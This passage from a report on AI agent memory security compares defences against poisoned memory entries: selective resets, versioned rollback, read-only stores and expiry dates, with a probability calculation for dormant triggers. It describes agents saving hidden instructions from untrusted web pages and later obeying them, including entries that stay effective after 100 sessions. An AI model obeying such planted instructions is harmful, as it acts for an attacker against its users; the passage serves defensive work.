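| Reset selected state | Items known to cause trouble, such as variables or access keys | Anything nobody thought to list |
| Versioned memory with rollback | Bad entries, once someone notices them | Actions the agent has already taken because of them |
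| Read-only mounts | New writes to shared reference material | Errors already in the material, and writes to other places |
| Expiry dates on notes | Dormant entries that nobody has noticed | Entries that come into use before the date |

In Xu and colleagues' data-analysis test, resetting all variables and intermediate results damaged tasks that had been going well. A selective reset keeps useful work, and Mao and colleagues suggest one for stale variables. Choosing what to reset is difficult, but a developer who knows which table an agent changed can reload that table and keep the rest.

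Every change to an entry in Anthropic's memory stores creates a saved version that nobody can edit, according to *Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to the service. Anthropic keeps these versions for 30 days and the most recent ones for longer. A customer who notices a planted instruction after a week can see when it arrived and restore the earlier text, but after three months the last clean version may be gone. The history can also preserve a password that an agent saved by mistake, so the service lets customers erase the contents of an old version.

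Memory stores are writable by default. The guide warns that an agent that reads untrusted web pages could save a hidden instruction and trust it in later sessions, and it recommends read-only access for any store the agent doesn't need to change. OpenAI's SDK has a similar setting that lets an agent read existing memory but generates no new notes after the run. Read-only access blocks the saving step, where Pulipaka and colleagues found the largest differences between models. But it also prevents the agent from learning from its mistakes, and developers often add memory for that purpose.

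An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed entry can wait. If each session has a probability *p* of raising the subject that triggers the entry, and the entry expires after *n* sessions, the chance that the subject comes up in time is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that a given session triggers the entry, is 2%, the chance of at least one trigger is 13% over 7 sessions, 45% over 30 and 87% over 100. In some of Das and colleagues' tests, an inherited aim was still effective after 100 unrelated sessions, so time alone may not weaken an entry. A short expiry date therefore helps a great deal when the trigger is rare. It does very little against an entry with a common trigger, such as email, which would come into use almost immediately.

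Expiry dates delete good notes as well as bad ones. A developer could move notes that a person has approved to a read-only store and let the rest expire after a week. The warning about decimal places in the bug-fix example would then survive if a programmer had approved it, but a rule an agent picked up from a web page would expire unless someone approved it too.
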